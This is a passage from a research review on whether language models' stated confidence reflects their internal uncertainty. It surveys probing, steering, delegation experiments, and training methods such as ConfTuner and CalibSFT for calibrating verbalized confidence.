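*Causal Evidence* read the model's internal state at the answer colon but did not alter it to see whether stated confidence changed. The later rating could not have drawn on that stored state, because the model gave the rating in a separate prompt. The state and the rating could both reflect how well the chosen option fits the question, which the model would have computed separately in each prompt. The paper describes its diagram of the two readouts as a functional scheme, not a claim about how information flows through the network.

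So the findings are compatible. Before the model answers a multiple-choice question, the network holds information that predicts the confidence it will later state. The rating it gives after an open answer depends on an estimate the network holds by then. Neither paper reports altering the information held at the colon before a multiple-choice answer and then asking for a rating, which would test whether that information also affects the rating.

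### Declining to answer

*Causal Evidence* mainly examined whether confidence affects behaviour. When allowed to decline, GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, and did so more often when its token-based confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77%. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict when the model would decline, even though it distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly, and less well than token-based confidence did (AUROC 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75).

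For causal evidence, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered Gemma, which changed the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7%. This is not conclusive, because the steering may simply push the model towards answering, without changing any estimate of whether it is right. They had built the steering direction by comparing trials in which an answer was much more probable than declining with trials in which the gap was small. Gemma was also not very selective about which questions it declined. It got 59% of its answers right at the most cautious setting, where it answered a third of the questions, compared with 54% when it answered nearly all of them.

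### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model's states can also contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two linear readouts on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first predicted how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts, using the model's state before it answered. The second predicted the confidence number the model would state, using its state after it was asked to rate its confidence without answering. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first readout explained up to 55% of the variance and the second up to 85%.

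The readouts for stated confidence and accuracy relied on nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This alone is weak evidence that the two are separate, because random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the readout for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. Most of what determines the stated number is evidently separate from what best predicts accuracy.

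They conclude that a model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong but fails to say so. That goes further than the evidence, because the accuracy readout was trained on answers marked right or wrong. It may have picked up features that go with difficult questions, such as the subject, which the network itself never combines into an estimate of its own accuracy. The two sets of directions also aren't completely separate, since their best-matched combinations correlated at up to 0.40.

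In a second experiment, Miao and Ungar asked the models to rate their confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. The direction that separated high from low confidence now pointed largely opposite to the one that separated high from low accuracy, with a cosine as low as −0.63. The cosine had reached +0.26 when the models only rated their confidence. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination, but written reasoning could not have caused the change, because their prompt asked for the rating first and they measured the models' internal states before the models had written anything. The instruction to solve the problem may have caused it.

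Steering also changed the model's stated confidence in a controlled way. To find the steering direction, Miao and Ungar compared internal states for the same question under instructions that ranged from extreme caution to confidence. The direction may therefore capture how a model follows such instructions more than how it judges a question. When they used the accuracy readout to set the steering strength for each question, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037. The combined system was well calibrated because an outside program supplied the estimate, so the model was not reporting its own estimate.

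These models gave their ratings before answering, so they had no answer to evaluate. This probably explains much of the contrast with Gemma, whose ratings of finished trivia answers did help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Acting on confidence without stating it

Researchers can look for an internal confidence signal in a model's behaviour, without asking the model for a number. An interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, avoids self-reports because developers train chatbots to produce plausible text. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), 17 models played a game in which they could answer each question themselves or pass it to a teammate whose record they had seen. A model that can use its own confidence should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

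Most models did this to a limited extent. After adjusting for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's length and topic, the correlation between a model's choice to answer and its earlier success on that question was at most 0.3. The choices correlated more strongly with the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. A model could not have read that entropy directly, because the earlier test was a separate conversation, but it may have recomputed something similar.

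Models also followed misleading signs of difficulty. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two players, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

Ackerman also asked some of the models directly how confident they were that they would get a question right. These ratings were usually more closely related to visible signs of difficulty, and less closely related to entropy, than the models' choices in the game were. A model's answer to a direct question about confidence can therefore reflect its uncertainty less accurately than a decision that depends on that uncertainty.

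In a second game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model would have to work out what it had probably said. Many models changed their answers more often than they did when told only that the earlier answer had been lost. The increase was at most about half of what perfect self-prediction would produce. Some models may have succeeded by answering more randomly, but none of the alternative strategies Ackerman tested explained the results for three GPT models.

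### What the stated number describes

When a model rates a short answer, the rating mainly reflects its judgement of how well the answer fits the question. In Gemma, much of this judgement is computed by the end of the answer, before the request for a rating. The swap experiment shows that the rating depends on this stored judgement as well as on the visible words, so a model can report something about its internal state by reading that state, not only by inferring it from the text. But the model is reading an evaluation of the answer, not the probability distribution that the software sampled the answer's tokens from.

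Kumaran and colleagues' results show where Gemma's confidence rating comes from, but they do not show that Gemma has privileged access, which would let it judge its own answers better than an outsider could. Gemma might use the same mechanism to judge an answer that someone else had written, and the study did not compare its ratings with another model's.

When a model rates its confidence before answering, it can only estimate how well it would do on the question. In Ackerman's tests, such ratings usually followed visible signs of difficulty more closely than the models' choices in the game did. Whether or not the model has an answer to judge, converting its estimate into a number biases the result toward high values and round figures. A stated "90%" is therefore a rough judgment of an answer or a question, not the probability that the model would give the same answer again.

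## Training models to state their probabilities

When asked for its confidence, a model usually states a number that is too high and only loosely related to its own probabilities. Training can change that number, but the direction depends on the training target. Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in nine of ten samples, five times with the single word "Sydney" and four times in a sentence. It has just replied "Sydney". Training on whether the answer is right would push its stated confidence towards 0%. Training on how often the model gives that answer, in any wording, would push it towards 90%, and training on the probability of the exact reply would push it towards about 50%.

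Geiping notes that most training of this kind uses correctness as the training signal. It therefore teaches a model to predict whether its answers are correct rather than to describe its own output distribution.

### What a squared-error penalty rewards

To train on correctness, developers don't need to know how confident the model should have been. They only need to mark each answer as right (1) or wrong (0) and use the Brier score, the squared difference between that mark and the stated confidence c, as the penalty. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

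p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The model can't reduce the first term by changing c, and the second term is zero only when c equals p. Squaring the difference matters because, with a penalty on the absolute difference, the expected penalty would be p + c(1 − 2p), which falls as c rises whenever p is above one half. The model would then minimize that penalty by stating 100% for every answer that was more likely right than wrong.

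In practice, p is the share of right answers among all the cases the model can't tell apart. If it gets 30% of obscure dates right and can't tell which, it does best to state 30% for each. Anything that helps it separate right answers from wrong ones lowers the penalty, such as the topic of the question or an internal sign that recall has failed. The formula doesn't include the probability the model gave its own answer, so that probability can differ from the stated one as widely as it does for "Sydney".

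### Learning from past success rates

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to train a model this way, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, on about 10,000 of its own answers to arithmetic questions. They labelled each answer with a confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. These labels are crude because an easy question such as 10 × 10 gets a low confidence if GPT-3 usually fails at two-digit multiplication.

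All the training questions involved addition or subtraction. Lin and colleagues then tested the model on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. Its stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the probability of its answer tokens and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, however, they scored 0.155, no better than a constant guess (0.153) and worse than token probability (0.104).

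In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) set a separate target for each answer. They sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and counted different wordings of the same answer together. They then fitted a curve that converts an answer's share of the samples into how often answers with that share were right. If answers with a 90% share are right only half the time, the curve turns 90% into 50%. Finally, they divided the results into five bands, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tuned the model to give an answer followed by the matching phrase.

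The method starts with how often the model gives an answer and uses this to produce a target based on correctness. It raised the AUROC of Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence from 0.55 to 0.78 on questions about social situations, and from 0.55 to 0.74 on exam questions. Grouping 20 fresh samples by meaning takes far more computation per question and scored 0.60 and 0.65, respectively.

When Hager and colleagues skipped the curve and trained on the raw shares, the AUROC on the social questions was only 0.68. The curve never reverses the order of two shares, so its benefit may come from spreading the answers more evenly over the five phrases. AUROC measures how well the phrases predict correctness, not how well they describe how often the model gives an answer. Kirchhof and colleagues came closer to using that frequency as the target when they tried to teach a model to summarize its possible answers,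 but the training largely failed on new questions.

### Why training needs examples of doubt

A small study of Gemma 3 4B shows how easily the choice of examples can ruin this kind of training. In the preregistered study *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the confidence target by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The target therefore reflects the model's success rate, not the self-consistency named in the title. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target was 5% even though its answers were perfectly consistent.

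The plan kept only the questions on which Gemma's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high targets, and the model learned to keep stating high confidence. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, this result required stopping.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which he had not planned to do. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 he got from the entropy of the first answer token. A control model trained on shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. But accuracy again fell by 7.5 percentage points, and nearly every reported confidence was either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22% of the time and those given 95% were right 77%, which implies a calibration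 error of about 0.18.

Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample count and attributes the difference to information lost in compression. But the count uses the answer key, so it nearly reveals the result. A model could observe only the agreement among its own samples, which would presumably have a lower AUROC.

Hager and colleagues faced the same conflict between showing a model its errors and teaching it to repeat them. In a small model called Instruct-T5, adding up to three wrong answers per question to the training data raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, propose a way to avoid this. They train the model on the confidence number after both right and wrong answers, but on the reasoning and answer only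 when the answer is right.

### Training the number itself

Ordinary fine-tuning requires someone to choose the right number for each example. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this by applying the squared penalty to all the numbers the model might have written. Let q_i be the probability the model gives to writing i as its percentage, and y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is

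Σ_i q_i (y − i/100)².

Its expected value is p(1 − p) + Σ_i q_i (i/100 − p)², by the earlier derivation. The second term is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to 100p. A model with a two-in-three chance of being right should therefore write 67 every time, at any sampling temperature. A perfectly trained model would also lose the spread of probability over the digits, which held useful information in Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests.

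The method needs only one answer per question. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, reduced its calibration error on new HotpotQA questions from 0.48 to 0.04. Qwen2.5 7B improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.42, so a loss with the right minimum doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

### How early habits limit reinforcement learning

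In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A squared penalty alone would be a poor reward, because the model could avoid any loss by giving an answer it could tell was wrong and stating 0%. A common solution, from a method called RLCR, adds a point for a right answer:

reward = y − (c − y)².

When c has its best value, p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher one.

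The difficulty is that the model learns only from numbers it actually writes. Wang and colleagues sampled replies from three models and found fewer than 5% with a stated confidence below 50%, with high numbers common even on wrong answers. They show that the push towards or away from each number is proportional to the probability of writing it:

push on number i = q_i × (its expected reward − the average expected reward).

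Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 95 with probability 0.99 and 30 with probability 0.01. Writing 30 would reduce the expected penalty from 0.63 to 0.21, but the push towards it is only about 0.004. If the model were equally likely to write either number, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. Wang and colleagues sampled eight replies per question, which would give only an 8% chance of seeing a 30.

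Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and set each reply's target halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's mark, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30% of the replies are right, the right ones get a target of 65% and the wrong ones 15%. The average target still matches the success rate, since 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 15% = 30%. Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0% or 100%, they also draw equal numbers of examples for each target value to give the model practice with the whole scale.

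With Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning after CalibSFT reduced calibration error on mathematics to 0.09, compared with 0.14 for reinforcement learning alone. AUROC rose from 0.72 in the untrained model to 0.86 with CalibSFT and 0.82 without it. The model's initial habits therefore limit how much reinforcement learning helps, but don't prevent improvement. CalibSFT also improved average calibration error and AUROC for the four other reinforcement methods in the study.

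### Training on the model's own probabilities

Very few studies train a model's stated confidence to match its own token probabilities. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) did this for multiple-choice questions in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, whether or not the model's answer was right. They had a model answer and state its confidence, then copied the reply, replacing the stated number with the probability of the chosen letter. They then trained the model to prefer the copy, using direct preference optimization.

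After training, the average gap between stated confidence and token probability fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, but grew from 23 to 49 for Mistral-7B and from 39 to 44 for Llama-3.2-3B. The rank correlation between the two also fell on average for both Mistral and Llama. Even Gemma's improvement is doubtful, because most of its stated confidences and token probabilities were already between 90% and 100%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training may just have pushed its stated confidences even higher.

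The training method may explain some of the failures. Each training pair marks one number as better than another without indicating how far apart they are, so an error of one point counts the same as an error of fifty. The labels may also have become outdated, because they described the original model. Llama's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 47% to 64% during training, so the probabilities it gave to the answer letters had evidently changed by the end.

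Geiping argues that such outdated labels teach the wrong skill. If a label is 67% but the updated model now gives the token 50%, the model can't get the label by reading its current state and can fit it only by inferring 67% from the text. He therefore prefers to compute each label from the current model, on conversations it has just produced.

His training questions are also much closer to the original problem. After an ordinary exchange, a second question quotes one token and asks what probability the model had assigned to the token that came next, which token had ranked third, or what the entropy was. Earlier studies in his comparison either trained on outward behaviour, used a separate model to report, or asked about states experimenters had injected. The training succeeded for several of these quantities without reducing the models' general abilities. But a model can meet his criteria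 even if an outsider with enough computation could infer the same quantity, so meeting them doesn't establish privileged access.

### What carries over to new topics

If training taught a model to detect a general signal of uncertainty in its internal states, the skill should transfer to topics that training didn't cover. The table shows calibration error and AUROC before and after training. The first two rows are for Llama 3.1 8B trained with ConfTuner on HotpotQA, the next three are for the same model trained on school mathematics, and the last four are for Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics by Wang and colleagues.

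| Training | Tested on | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA | Trivia | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| ConfTuner, mathematics | Mathematics | 0.19 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.70 |
| ConfTuner, mathematics | HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.23 | 0.69 → 0.66 |
| ConfTuner, mathematics | Trivia | 0.19 → 0.10 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| CalibSFT only | Mathematics | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
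| CalibSFT only | General questions | 0.47 → 0.25 | 0.66 → 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | Mathematics | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.72 → 0.86 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | General questions | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.71 |

Calibration error fell in every row, but fine-tuning on mathematics did not improve the ranking of answers to factual questions and in two cases made it worse. Lowering all of an overconfident model's stated probabilities can improve its calibration without improving its ranking, and what the models learned about ranking seems to have been mostly specific to mathematics. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over better, though AUROC rose about a third as much on general questions as on mathematics.

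Transfer between similar kinds of question is easier. Training on HotpotQA helped with trivia, which also tests factual recall. Cacioli's model, trained on trivia, improved its AUROC on a broad set of exam questions from 0.535 to 0.616. Its accuracy on those questions also rose from 54% to 77%, probably in part because it had begun to answer in a different format, so the two AUROCs are based on different answers.

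### Reading its own state or recognizing hard questions

Lin and colleagues recognized that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated speaker, without reporting any belief of its own. To see whether GPT-3 had just learned which problems are hard, they fitted a simple classifier to visible features such as the operation and the number of digits. GPT-3 clearly did better than the classifier on multiplication and division, with a Brier score of 0.127 against 0.177, but the scores were nearly the same on questions with several right answers (0.290 and 0.297). Visible difficulty could therefore account for much of GPT-3's result on the questions with several right answers, but not on multiplication and division.

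ConfTuner's reports also depend on more than the question. Across five datasets, Llama's average AUROC was 0.67 when it stated its confidence after the answer and 0.64 when it did so before. But another model can also judge a finished answer. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings were slightly better than GPT-4o's own (0.63 against 0.59), although Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal states. GPT-4o had no such training, so the comparison doesn't show whether training GPT-4o on its own answers would have given it an advantage.

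Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on exam questions, a comparison missing from the other studies of trained confidence. When shown the answers, Qwen judged both its own and Llama's more accurately than Llama did, probably because it had more knowledge of the material. When shown only the questions, the two models predicted success about equally well, whichever one was answering.

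This counts against self-knowledge, but one of the main comparisons is less informative than it looks. Llama scored 77.6% at predicting whether it would answer a question correctly, and Qwen scored 78.2% at predicting the same thing about Llama. Llama gets 78.3% of such exam questions right, so always predicting success would score about as well, and neither model had much room to show an advantage. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern without training and in other model families.

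They also trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models. On average, this version predicted each model's success better than one trained only on that model's record, by 2.2 percentage points of accuracy and 0.04 of AUROC. It had eight times as many training examples, but most were about other models, so much of what helps predict one model's success must also apply to the others. *Strangers to Themselves* found something similar for behaviour such as sycophancy, where models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own history than from another model's.

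Such results could still hide a small private signal. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out that models of similar size get mostly the same questions right, about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics. Another model's internal states can therefore predict a target model's success just by reflecting that other model's own chance of being right. The researchers trained linear readouts to predict whether a model would be right from its internal state at the end of the question, and compared them with readouts from other models' states. Over all questions, a model's own states gave little or no advantage.

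Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's states did, for all three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On mathematics, they still had no advantage. The selection may exaggerate the effect, because on these questions any sign that the other model will succeed is misleading. But it should do the same for mathematics, so the difference suggests that a model's states contain some information about its own memory for facts. The researchers extracted that information with a separate classifier, and it remains unclear whether models trained to state their confidence use it.
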